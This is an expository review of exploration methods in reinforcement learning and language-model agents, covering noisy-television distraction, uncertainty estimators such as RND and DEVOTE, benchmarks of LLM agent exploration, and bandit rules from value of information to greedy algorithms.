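Four of the six directed agents did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement is a strong competitor here because the grid has no obstacles and a random walk easily drifts into the learnable half. The two RND agents differed only in whether their estimator took pictures or positions as input. A position soon becomes familiar, but every random picture is new. The count-based agent's poor result is harder to explain, because noise in the pictures doesn't affect its counts. Covering the grid evenly wouldn't produce such a large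 error, since the RND agent that used positions spent about half its final steps in each half and did well. The count-based agent may have had trouble learning to follow a bonus that kept changing.

The most successful agent used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error would remain at each cell after training. Its reward was

current prediction error − estimated remaining error

so it was high only where the agent could still improve. The critic needed only about 400 steps to come within 5 percent of the true noise level in the noisy half, long before the agent could predict the learnable pictures. This was possible because judging how hard a picture is to predict is easier than predicting it.

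Ensembles should also resist noise once they have enough data. Hou and colleagues tested this with a simulated car in a valley, adding a control that replaced the car's observation with random numbers when switched on. An agent that sought ensemble disagreement visited 91 percent of the possible combinations of position and speed without the noise and 61 percent with it. An RND agent fell from 46 to 28 percent. Their own agent, which was rewarded for improving its predictions, fell from 77 to 67 percent, the highest coverage of any agent with noise. The largest fall, from 91 to 13 percent, was for an agent that measured prediction error using only features it could control, a restriction that offers little protection against noise the agent switches on itself.

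A noisy television can distract an agent without greatly reducing its success at the task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment with one in a room of a small maze. A PPO agent with an RND bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach goals, even after it had found the goal. Its success rate fell by about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for the other agent.

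### Three readings of one ensemble

The same ensemble can give a misleading signal or a useful one, depending on how the agent uses it. In *Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning*, Scholz, Bertram and colleagues (2024) simulated a small four-jet vehicle that had to learn *affordances*, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The vehicle could learn to predict how obstacles would block it and how force fields would push it sideways. A fog field also added unpredictable random noise to its observed position.

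Each of five networks predicted the vehicle's next movement as a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers compared three signals for choosing where to go:

- the average of the predicted standard deviations, which measures aleatoric uncertainty once the networks have learned;
- the spread of the predicted means, a measure of epistemic uncertainty;
- the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the five whole distributions differ.

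The vehicle that used the first signal spent the most time in the fog and learned the affordances worst. The second signal kept the vehicle partly out of the fog. The third kept it out most effectively and led to the fastest learning and the lowest final error. Fog probably affects the second signal because networks trained on noisy data predict slightly different means. The divergence measures those differences relative to the predicted noise. Two distributions whose means differ by 0.1 barely overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.02, but are almost identical if each has a standard deviation of 1.

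The study is weaker evidence that directed exploration beats random exploration. The random data contained much higher speeds than the directed agents ever reached, so Scholz and colleagues lowered the speeds in the test. They also limited the test to an area with learnable affordances. Both choices are reasonable for comparing the three signals, but they favour the directed agents over the random one.

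### Real ignorance that doesn't matter

An agent can also be right about what it doesn't know and still waste time exploring, because what it would learn is irrelevant to its task. For example, a robot that has never seen a kitchen in evening light can learn how it looks, but that may not help it make tea. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* that when an agent learns from images, changes in texture, lighting and background often make novelty bonuses misleading.

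Their agent, TEB, measures how different two states are by what happens in them:

distance = c₁ × difference in reward + c₂ × distance between the likely next states

Two views of the same kitchen in different light then count as almost the same state. The agent gets a bonus for moving to states that are farther, by this measure, from the average of a batch of its experience. The bonus is a form of potential-based shaping.

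Before the agent has found any reward, all the differences in reward are zero, so the measure's distances all shrink to zero. TEB therefore uses predicted rewards with some random variation, which keeps the distances above zero. But the agent can't learn from random variation which differences matter, so the measure is least informative when the agent most needs to explore.

TEB learned faster than the other methods on six robot-arm tasks with images and infrequent rewards, over three runs each. An ICM agent also improved when given TEB's way of representing images, which supports the idea that irrelevant detail had been part of the problem. In one maze, TEB covered 87 percent of the area in 100,000 steps, compared with 42 percent for RND and 38 percent for ensemble disagreement. The mazes had no rewards and no images, so there was no irrelevant scenery to ignore, and TEB's lead there must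 have another cause.

### Three ways an estimate can fail

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* examines the other fault, a bad estimate of the agent's uncertainty. The researchers found three separate problems in agents that use neural networks to estimate uncertainty about long-term value, and combined a remedy for each in an algorithm called DEVOTE.

The first problem is that the uncertainty estimate can shrink to almost nothing between data points. Many methods add a fixed random function g to the output of a trainable network f and use several such pairs. Training makes f cancel g wherever there are data, and whatever remains of g elsewhere measures the uncertainty. This works only if cancelling g at the data points doesn't also cancel it in between. But g is usually a random network of ReLU units, which is often close to a straight line over the range of the data.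 If the data are at inputs 1 and 9 and f cancels a straight line at both, f can easily cancel the line at 5 as well, so the agent becomes confident about a region it has never seen.

DEVOTE instead builds g from many cosine waves with random frequencies. A setting called the length scale controls how quickly the function varies, and so how far from the data the agent remains confident. The researchers compared the methods on eight standard datasets with a gap in the middle of the training data. They scored each method by how often it assigned more uncertainty to a badly predicted input from the gap than to a familiar input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cosine waves were best at recognising these unfamiliar inputs, scoring 0.84 at the best length scale, compared with 0.75 for ReLU networks and 0.73 for an ordinary ensemble. But the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty matched the size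 of its errors better, with an average correlation of 0.30 compared with about 0.18 for the other two.

The second problem is that random noise leaks into the values the agent learns. An agent learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state, and that estimate contains g too. In effect, f learns from the reward

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose the true reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and g is 0.5 for the current action and −0.3 for the next. The network then learns as though the reward were about −0.8. DEVOTE avoids this by using three networks. The first learns the value of the task from true rewards alone. The second learns to cancel g, and the remainder measures how unfamiliar an action is. The third passes that unfamiliarity back from later states to earlier ones, much as the uncertainty Bellman equation does for variance.

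To test this remedy, the researchers held a policy fixed and compared the learned values with simulated returns. In a pole-balancing task, separating the networks improved both the values and the uncertainty estimates at every length scale. In a running "cheetah" task, it improved the uncertainty estimates only at length scales of 2.5 and above.

The third problem is that a network can lose its ability to adapt. Exploration gives it a moving target, and after long training on one, many of its units produce almost no output and the policy gets stuck. DEVOTE regularly mixes the weights of its exploration networks with fresh random ones:

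new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × random weights

with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. It leaves the network that holds the task values alone. In a U-shaped maze, an agent without these partial resets stayed in the part it had already explored, while an agent with them went on into the other corridor. Inactive units are not the whole explanation, since a moderate λ got rid of nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little.

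#### Uneven rivals

The experiments compared DEVOTE with four other agents built on SAC, with five runs each. Plain SAC explored by random variation alone. The other three added an RND bonus, Thompson sampling with an ensemble, or SOMBRL's bonus for uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

With no task reward, DEVOTE visited more of a spiral maze and more of the cheetah's possible speeds than any other method, and it matched the best of the others on a 50-row DeepSea grid. RND beat plain SAC on DeepSea and the cheetah but failed in the maze. Thompson sampling did well in the maze but helped little elsewhere. SOMBRL was the most consistent of the other methods and beat SAC in all three environments.

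Two other tasks had a reward that taught a useful skill but could leave the agent stuck. A four-legged "ant" earned reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall, and a robot arm earned reward for lifting a cube but got no hint of where to put it. DEVOTE earned the most reward in both. RND was the only other method that got the ant to its goal, but with the robot arm it moved the cube through fewer positions than plain SAC did.

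RND did well on the ant but poorly in the spiral maze, so a researcher who tested it on only one of them would have either recommended it or concluded that directed exploration doesn't work. RND and DEVOTE rely on the same basic signal, the part of a fixed random function that a trained network hasn't yet learned to match. Much of the difference between them probably comes from the shape of that function, how the agent passes the signal back, and the partial resets.

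Tuning may also account for some of DEVOTE's lead. The researchers chose its length scale for each environment based on how well it explored, while the competing methods used shared settings. The best length scale was 1 in the spiral maze but 7.5 for the cheetah.

DEVOTE also does not solve the noisy television problem. Its signal fades as inputs become familiar, so it does not fade for random pictures, which never become familiar. None of the five environments contained such a source of noise.

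### Older verdicts against directed exploration

These results weaken some of the earlier evidence against checking, because when a bonus loses to epsilon-greedy, the agent may have been checking the wrong things. For instance, the novelty and surprise bonuses in the Atari comparison can all send an agent to places where it has nothing useful to learn.

Bad estimates don't explain every loss, however. The optimistic agent in the corridor lost reward by checking even though it kept perfect records of all ten doors. There is also no direct evidence that DEVOTE would reverse the Atari results, since its researchers didn't test it on Atari or on any task with images.

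Giving an agent the information it would otherwise have to estimate can separate the two explanations. Bhaskara and Wang gave an agent the true noise level of every cell. Its final error was 1.74, compared with 1.86 for the agent that had to estimate the noise and 2.35 for random movement, so the agent using estimates achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement over random movement. They measured how well the agents learned to predict pictures, not how much reward they earned. A similar test on an Atari game would be more decisive. If an agent with perfect knowledge of its own uncertainty still lost to epsilon-greedy, the problem would be checking in that game, not the estimator.

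## How much language-model agents check

The agents described so far update numerical estimates as they learn, but an agent built on a large language model usually keeps its trained network fixed while it works. It receives a text, called its *context*, that describes the situation and what has happened so far, and then writes its next action. Unless a designer adds them, it has no visit counts, ensemble or exploration bonus, so any checking must come from the model's training or its instructions. In several studies from 2026, models checked too little or in the wrong places. Calculating the uncertainty for the models changed their behaviour more reliably than asking them to explore.

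### Settling on one peer too early

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice much like the one between cupboards. In each of 50 rounds, the model passed an arithmetic question to peer A, which was right 60 percent of the time, or peer B, which was right 50 percent of the time. The model could see how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right. The prompt also included a reminder that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. The researchers ran the test 30 times with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

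All three models tended to pick a peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, so in many runs they asked A either nearly every time or hardly ever. A UCB rule kept trying both peers and asked A more often. GPT-5 spread its choices more widely than the other two models in several versions of the test, but it still often settled on one peer.

Some mistakes are unavoidable with peers this similar. Even an agent that asked each peer 25 times would see B ahead in about one run in five, and asking only B gives just five fewer correct answers over 50 rounds, on average, than asking only A. The failures were clearer when the gap was wider: when A was right 10 percent of the time and B 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B still often sent nearly every question to A.

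Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B an explicit uncertainty signal in a test where peer A was right 60 percent of the time and peer B 40 percent. With the ordinary prompt, the model chose B in most of the last ten rounds in 50 percent of runs, as expected of an agent that picks a peer at random and sticks with it. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt lowered that share to 23 percent. When a separate program calculated the scores and the model only had to read them, the share fell to zero and regret was almost the same as for the UCB rule.

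So the model could use the scores but couldn't reliably calculate them. But using them required little more than picking the larger of two numbers, and a stronger model might be able to calculate them. The researchers ran this test only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

Models also settled too early in groups where they could consult one peer per round. In a group of four different models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds. In another group, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage of text, and only two passages helped answer the question. The researchers reshuffled the passages for every question, so no peer stayed useful for long. Models that chose whom to ask did worse than models that asked at random.

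An optimistic rule called MACE did better than both. It predicts how useful a peer will be from features such as how much the peer's answer differs from the model's own, and it adds a bonus to that prediction when it has little experience with those features. MACE still did better after the researchers turned off its learning, so it had learned something lasting about which peers to ask.

### Staying close to past experiments

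A model can also write that it is going to explore and then choose options much like the ones it has already tried. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose experiments to find better proteins, catalysts or reaction conditions, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. For one reaction, a model could test 50 of the 1,728 possible combinations of ingredients and conditions, in ten batches of five.

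The language models mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning. Akke and colleagues rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed that aim and compared the ratings with the choices that followed. Higher ratings were not associated with rarer choices or with choices less like earlier experiments, and were only weakly associated with wider coverage. According to a separate statistical model, the language models chose less uncertain options than even a greedy rule that ignored uncertainty did.

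Akke and colleagues think the models do try to explore, as their stated aim suggests, but can't identify the uncertain options and stay close to the experiments listed in their context. The researchers call this *context-stickiness*. Telling the models explicitly to explore changed none of the measures of exploration.

A tool that reported the statistical model's predictions and uncertainty helped more, closing about half the gap between the language models and the uncertainty-seeking statistical rules. When the researchers also removed the list of past experiments, leaving the tool as the language models' only source of data, the models chose options about as uncertain as those Thompson sampling chose. Part of this change may have come from the models passing on the tool's recommendations, but their choices also matched their stated aims more closely than before.

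More exploration did not reliably improve results. Neither the tool nor removing the list consistently affected performance across the seven datasets, and no version of the language models beat the average statistical method overall. Staying close to past experiments may even help where good options are close together, but seven datasets were too few to confirm this.

### Completing tasks without learning the layout

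*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents learn about a place while working in it. In its benchmark, Task2Quiz, agents complete tasks in text games with rooms, containers, keys and locked doors, then answer questions about the game world. GPT-5.1 completed 69 percent of the tasks but answered only 50 percent of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed 34 percent of the tasks and answered 59 percent of the questions correctly. GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell between them on both measures.

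All four models did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can discover only by trying to open it. GPT-5.1 scored 63 percent on questions about where things were and 36 percent on hidden properties. Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is the main limit on how well agents understand an environment, ahead of poor memory.

The scoring makes this conclusion less certain. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct answer is "not answerable", so failing to explore doesn't by itself lower the score. The low scores on hidden properties might mean that the agents guessed about boxes they hadn't tried instead of answering "not answerable". The same rule might explain Qwen3-32B's high score, since an agent that has seen little can do well by recognising which questions it can't answer. Liu and colleagues did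 not test whether more exploration would raise the scores.

A more direct test is to give a model a ready-made record of someone else's exploration. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Theory of Space*, using simulated rooms that models saw as images. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 on questions about the layout when it received the record and 46.0 when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5 with the record and 57.3 when exploring for itself.

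The models' only task here was to explore. They took at least 14 steps, compared with about 9 for simple scripted explorers, but their picture of the rooms was no more accurate. They explored for long enough but chose poorly where to look, so many of their steps were redundant.

When the researchers moved objects after the exploration, the models often kept reporting the old positions even after seeing the new ones. By contrast, Akke and colleagues found that models working with experimental data changed their estimates too readily. An agent that checks can therefore lose the benefit by giving the result too little or too much weight.

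### Exploring before the task is known

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, made exploration a separate stage. Their procedure is called Explore-then-Act:

1. The agent explores for a fixed number of steps without knowing what its task will be.
2. It writes a summary of what it found, including the layout, which actions work and which fail.
3. It receives the task and works on it with the summary in its context.

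The researchers measured exploration by *coverage*, the share of places, objects and possible actions listed by the game software that the agent discovers. The three test environments involved household chores, science experiments and crafting, and agents could explore for up to 100 steps. To compare explorers fairly, the researchers gave all the explorers' summaries to the same model, Qwen3-4B, to attempt the tasks. The table shows averages over the three environments.

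| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Summaries from the weaker explorers made Qwen3-4B slightly worse at its tasks, probably because the incomplete notes distracted it more than they helped. Claude Opus 4.5 explored thoroughly, but its prompt included instructions to try the available actions systematically and not to rely on assumptions. Its high coverage is evidence that a capable model can check well when asked, but doesn't establish that it would do so unprompted.

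Training on tasks alone lowered coverage for both Qwen models. In one simulated bedroom, a model trained this way looked around once and reported that it had finished. Its training had rewarded it only for completing tasks, which gave it no incentive to investigate a room without one.

Ye and colleagues then trained models on a mix of the two, with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts, and rewarded exploration by the coverage achieved. After training on tasks alone, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 73.9 percent of tasks without an exploration stage and 73.5 percent with one. After mixed training, it succeeded in 77.2 percent without an exploration stage and 79.5 percent with one.

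More than half of the 5.6-point gain therefore came from the training and appeared even when the agent did not explore beforehand. One likely reason is that the agent learned to respond to failure. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63 to 25 percent.

These success rates do not account for the exploration steps. Taking up to 100 steps to gain 2.3 points is probably not worthwhile for a single task, although it might be if the agent does many tasks in the same place. With only 10 steps of exploration, summaries from both the model with mixed training and the one trained only on tasks made Qwen3-4B less successful in the household environment than it was with no exploration. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that many real environments are too large to explore in advance.

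### Counting what each action does

An agent can also keep an explicit record of uncertainty while it works. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built such an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and later levels can introduce new objects and rules.

OPINE-World uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write a Python program that predicts what each action will do. Whenever the game contradicts a prediction, Claude repairs the program. Claude also keeps written notes on possible explanations, and a planner uses the program to search for winning moves. On top of this sits a "Bayesian layer", which keeps count of what each action has done to each type of object in each kind of surroundings. If a combination has come up n times and the layer is tracking m kinds of effect, the layer estimates

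P(effect) = (1 + times this effect occurred)/(m + n)

η = entropy of these probabilities/log m

The uncertainty η is 1 if all effects look equally likely and approaches 0 as one effect comes to dominate.

Suppose the agent has pressed "right" ten times. The player moved six times and stayed put four times, so with two possible effects η is 0.98. The games have no randomness, so a mixed record means the agent has overlooked something. The layer ranks combinations by n × η, which favours those with mixed results over many trials, and prompts Claude for a property that would explain the highest-ranked ones. Here the property is whether there is a wall to the player's right. The player moved all six times when there was no wall and stayed put all four times when there was one.

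The layer then gives each part of the split record a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (times the most common effect occurred)/(n + 1)

This score is 0.14 without a wall and 0.20 with one. The unsplit record would have scored 0.45 by the same formula, and a combination the agent had never tried would score 1. A second list ranks every pairing of object type and action by a random draw from the layer's probability distribution over how predictable that pairing is, similar to Thompson sampling. Claude sees these priorities when it decides what to try next.

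The method treats all unexplained variation as epistemic uncertainty. In a game with dice, priorities would stay high no matter how often the agent rolled the dice, so Courtis and colleagues limit their claims to games without randomness.

#### Results on the 25 public games

The full system scored 78.40 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how efficiently it acts compared with people. Without the Bayesian layer, the system scored 58.16 percent, so the layer accounts for 20.24 points of the 76.9-point improvement and the rest of the system accounts for the other 56.66.

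In a shorter comparison, with 400 actions per game, Courtis and colleagues also replaced the layer with a form of epsilon-greedy. Each time the agent proposed a sequence of actions, it had a 10 percent chance of heading for a random object instead.

| Version | Score | Levels completed | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.97 | 141 of 183 | 13 of 25 |
| No Bayesian layer | 52.96 | 115 of 183 | 8 of 25 |
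| Epsilon-greedy | 39.49 | 106 of 183 | 7 of 25 |

Random exploration did worse than removing the layer. Without the layer, Claude still chose its own experiments, while random actions could interrupt a plan that was already working. The researchers tried only one value of ε, and a lower one might have done less harm.

Almost all of the layer's benefit in the longer test came from ten games. In one of them, wa30, the score rose from 5 to 100 with the layer. Without it, the agent kept testing a few familiar objects after they stopped producing progress. In cn04, the agent without the layer tried one arrangement of pieces after another and never properly worked out what a button did. With the layer, its score rose from 47.6 to 100.

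The layer made little or no difference in most of the other games. In nine, both versions scored the maximum of 100. In five more, the layer added less than 5 points. Two of these, bp35 and lf52, were too hard for the system with or without the layer, and neither version scored above 5. In sb26, the system scored 89.8 with the layer and 100 without it, which Courtis and colleagues attribute to a planning error after the model's context was reset. In tr87, the agent used actions to investigate an uncertainty unrelated to the goal, although it still scored 100.

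### Separating exploration from prior knowledge

The 20.24 points don't measure the benefit of exploration alone, because the Bayesian layer also helps Claude interpret what it has already seen. Courtis and colleagues tested this by giving different versions of the system the same record of 757 actions from one game, without letting them choose their own actions. With the layer, the resulting programs predicted 83.9 percent of new transitions correctly, compared with 71.6 percent without it. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, but some of the layer's benefit in the full test may have come from better programs. A further test could separate the two effects by showing the priorities to the part of the system that chooses actions and hiding the layer's findings from the part that writes the program.

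Another complication is that Claude was trained on text about keys, doors and switches, and it can propose a wall as the reason a player sometimes fails to move. Every version of OPINE-World had this prior knowledge, so the knowledge alone can't explain the difference between them. But the layer may depend on it, since a record of mixed results is useful only with some idea of what to look for. The same counts might be far less useful to a model with less of this knowledge.

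The 1.5 percent score is an even less direct comparison. The bare model lacked the program, the planner and the notes as well as the layer, and it did not use the same amount of computation. The full system could use up to 2 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) on a single game.

Akke and colleagues varied prior knowledge directly by using three prompts. One named the real chemicals, another gave mostly generic labels with chemical properties, and the third disguised the problem as a choice among unrelated items such as cars and trees. Prior knowledge gave an average advantage of about one batch of experiments, but the 95 percent interval ran from slightly below zero to 2.6 batches. The models overreacted to new data with all three prompts, and Akke and colleagues argue that context-stickiness does not depend on a model's prior knowledge of the subject.

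To test whether their agents had merely memorised typical households, Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what an agent had to do before using them, and added similar-looking distractors. The model trained only on tasks then succeeded much less often. The model with mixed training and an exploration stage had the highest success rate and the smallest drop. This result is better evidence that it learned from the environment than its score in familiar households.

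According to Courtis and colleagues, by July 2026 the newer GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored about 4.6 times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as Claude Opus 4.8 alone, and NVIDIA's NOOA system reached 85.1 percent using GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol checks more on its own or makes better use of what it finds.

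## Deciding how much to check

An agent can weigh each check against the reward it would give up by making it, a middle ground between checking everything and exploring at random. Several methods do this, differing mainly in what information they treat as valuable and whether they account for the time left.

### What a check is worth

The *value of information* is how much an agent can expect its decision to improve if it sees a result before deciding:

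value of information = E[value of the best option after the result] − value of the best option now

Suppose a robot knows a door that always gives a reward of 0.6. An unfamiliar door beside it has a 20 percent chance of always giving 0.9 and an 80 percent chance of always giving 0.2. Opening it once shows the robot which reward it gives. The robot can then choose the better door, for an average reward of 0.66 per step, so the information is worth 0.06 per step. But that first opening gives 0.26 less on average than the known door, so the robot needs at least five more steps to make up the expected loss.

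Checking is therefore useful only if it could change the decision and enough time remains to benefit from the change. If the unfamiliar door could give a reward of at most 0.5, the robot would have no reason to open it, however unsure it was about the door. The optimistic agent facing ten unopened doors had a 50% chance of finding a better one, but it still needed about 135 steps to break even.

When results are noisy, a series of checks may be useful even if a single check is not. The robot's left cupboard holds a cup 70 percent of the time, and its right one has held a cup on 2 of 4 tries. If the robot began with no opinion about the right cupboard, finding one more cup there would raise its estimate only from 50 to 57 percent, too little to make it switch. It would need to find a cup five times in a row, which has a 1 in 12 chance. If it stops checking the first time the cupboard is empty,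 it loses an average of 0.29 cups during the checks, compared with using the left cupboard, and gains an average of 0.0023 cups on each later request. The plan is worthwhile only if the family will ask for tea about 130 more times.

### Regret per bit of information

Working out the value of every possible series of checks is usually intractable. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a simpler comparison. At each step, the agent sets the probabilities of its actions to minimise

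(expected regret of this step)² / (information gained about which option is best)

The denominator is the number of bits by which the next observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about which option is best. Learning exactly how bad a bad door is adds nothing to this number unless it helps identify the best door.

Suppose one of 100 doors gives a reward of 1, the rest give 0, and the agent has no clue which door is the good one. A noticeboard shows its number, but reading the board takes a step and gives a reward of at most 0.5. Thompson sampling never reads the board, because in every draw from its beliefs some door gives a higher reward. It opens about 50 doors on average before it finds the right one. The information ratio is about 12 for opening a door, which gives 0.08 bits, and about 0.14 for reading the board, which gives 6.6 bits. Information-directed sampling therefore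 reads the board first and loses less than 1 unit of reward in all. It would also have a reason to press the button that reveals the coins' values in the corridor where optimism and Thompson sampling both failed.

Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, describe the ratio as roughly the price of a bit of information. If its average over T steps is Γ and the agent starts with H units of uncertainty about which option is best, expected regret is at most

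√(ΓHT)

However, the ratio does not depend on how many steps remain, so an agent that minimises it may give up reward to learn about the best option when it has no time left to use what it learns.

### Settling for a good option

Thompson sampling has the same weakness when there are many options and little time. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, illustrate it with options that each pay a fixed amount, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With 1,000 options and 50 tries, no algorithm has more than a 5 percent chance of trying the best one. Thompson sampling still keeps searching for it. The algorithm draws a possible payment for each untried option, and with hundreds of these, at least one draw nearly always beats the best payment so far. The agent then tries a new option, which pays 0.5 on average. With infinitely many options, it never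 tries the same one twice.

Their remedy, *satisficing* Thompson sampling, changes the target from the best option to the first one that is good enough. The 2017 version works as follows:

1. Draw one plausible set of payments from current beliefs.
2. Find the best option in that draw.
3. Look for the earliest option already tried whose payment in the draw is within ε of the best.
4. Take that option if there is one, and otherwise take the best option in the draw.

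Here ε is a tolerance, not the probability of a random action. At ε = 0 the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling.

With infinitely many options and a discount factor γ, ordinary Thompson sampling loses an average of 0.5 at every step, a total discounted regret of

1/(2(1 − γ))

Satisficing with ε = √(1 − γ) brings this down to at most

1/√(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99, the total losses are 50 units and at most 10 units, respectively. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent needs about ten tries to find an option that pays at least 0.9, and it loses about 5 units during the search. Afterwards it falls short by an average of 0.05 per step, losing about 5 more units in total. A tolerance of 0.5 would almost eliminate the search, but the agent would lose about 25 units afterwards. For γ = 0.9999, the total losses are 5,000 units and at most 100 units.

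Satisficing works here because a good enough option is much easier to identify than the best one. Identifying the best of a million equally promising options takes about 20 bits of information, while identifying the first option within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits, however many options there are.

Russo and colleagues also simulated four kinds of problem with 250 options and 500 steps. Some had noisy rewards, and in one, trying an option gave information about related options. Satisficing reduced regret faster than ordinary Thompson sampling in the early steps of all four. However, they designed the problems so that good options were much easier to find than the best one, and they had to choose how far below the best an acceptable option could be. In a long enough run, ordinary Thompson sampling should overtake an agent that settles for an option slightly worse than the best.

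The *knowledge gradient*, an older rule, also takes the remaining time into account and can accept an option that isn't the best. But it plans only one step ahead, so it would assign no value to another look inside the right cupboard. Russo and Van Roy note that it has no performance guarantee.

### When acting greedily explores enough

Thompson sampling also wastes effort on problems that need little deliberate exploration, where greedier rules usually do better. The simplest greedy agent tries each option once and from then on takes the one with the best average reward. Researchers have studied it mostly in *bandit problems*, where the agent can try any option in one step and its choice has no effect on later options.

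Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, found that the best approach changes at about √T options in a run of T steps, or 100 options in 10,000 steps. With fewer options, an optimistic rule has close to the lowest possible regret. With more, trying every option even once loses too much reward, so the agent should pick a random subset and ignore the rest. In their main simulations, a greedy agent with a random subset beat UCB and Thompson sampling, even when those rules also used subsets.

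When there are many options, a greedy agent that drops a good one after a poor first result probably still has another that is nearly as good, while an optimistic agent goes on retesting mediocre ones. The greedy agent's advantage depends on good options being reasonably common. When Bayati and colleagues cut the number of options from 300 to 8 in a test based on letter-recognition data, the greedy agent did much worse.

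Two other simulations gave different results for greedy agents. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), 64 of 2,000 options had an average reward of 0.9, and the rest averaged 0.5 or less. A greedy agent limited to a subset of the options beat its closest rival over 5,000 steps, though both knew in advance how common good options were. In *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (2025), with 5,000 options and 10,000 steps, the greedy agent settled on a worse option than an agent that chose actions for the information they provided.

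#### Getting stuck when options are few

Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. There is a 15 percent chance that the better option gives 0 on its first try and the worse one gives 1. The worse option's average then stays above the better option's average of zero, so the greedy agent never returns to the better option and loses an average of 0.2 per step. Trying each option five times at the start would reduce the chance of this to about 0.2 percent. But *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that no fixed amount of initial exploration eliminates the danger, so average regret still grows in proportion to time.

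In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved that a greedy agent avoids getting stuck on a worse option exactly when knowing that option's reward is enough to tell that it is not the best. The proof covers problems with finitely many possible sets of rewards. For example, an agent that knows one of the doors gives a reward of 0.9 can reject a door that gives 0.6 without trying the others. Without that knowledge, the 0.6 door might be the best, and the agent has some chance of staying there forever. When the condition holds, the problem is so easy that any reasonable algorithm succeeds. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy choice fails in most of the bandit problems that researchers study, although the chance of getting stuck may be very small.

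Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, accept a small chance of getting stuck if avoiding it would take too long. Their agent takes the option with the highest

(successes + α)/(tries + β)

which amounts to giving every option some imaginary successes at the start. With α = β = 3, the left, middle and right cupboards score 0.709, 0.515 and 0.714. The robot opens the right one next, but a single empty look sends it back to the left. The UCB rule sent it to the right cupboard 25 more times. Zhou and colleagues call the rule greedy, but it takes account of how often the agent has tried each option, so it is really directed exploration with a little optimism that soon fades.

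They set α and β by balancing two losses. More imaginary successes make the agent slower to give up on bad options, but the chance of settling on the wrong option falls exponentially. The table gives average results for two options over 1,200 steps and the time each method took to simulate a problem 5,000 times.

| Rule | Regret | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Purely greedy | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 23.4 | 1.1 |
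| UCB | 21.4 | 1.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Information-directed sampling | 4.8 | 6,211 |
| Greedy with imaginary successes | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Across 24 set-ups with two or five options, the last rule's regret was 13.5 percent lower on average than the best rival's. The rule used the length of the run to set α and β. A version that did not use the length still had 10.2 percent lower regret. All rewards were 0 or 1, and the advantage tended to shrink with five options.

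#### Variety that explores for the agent

A greedy agent may also try every option because its circumstances vary. Suppose a doctor always prescribes whichever of two drugs looks better for the patient. If patients differ enough, each drug looks better for some of them, and the doctor keeps learning about both. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two options and enough variety in circumstances, a greedy agent's regret grows as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms.

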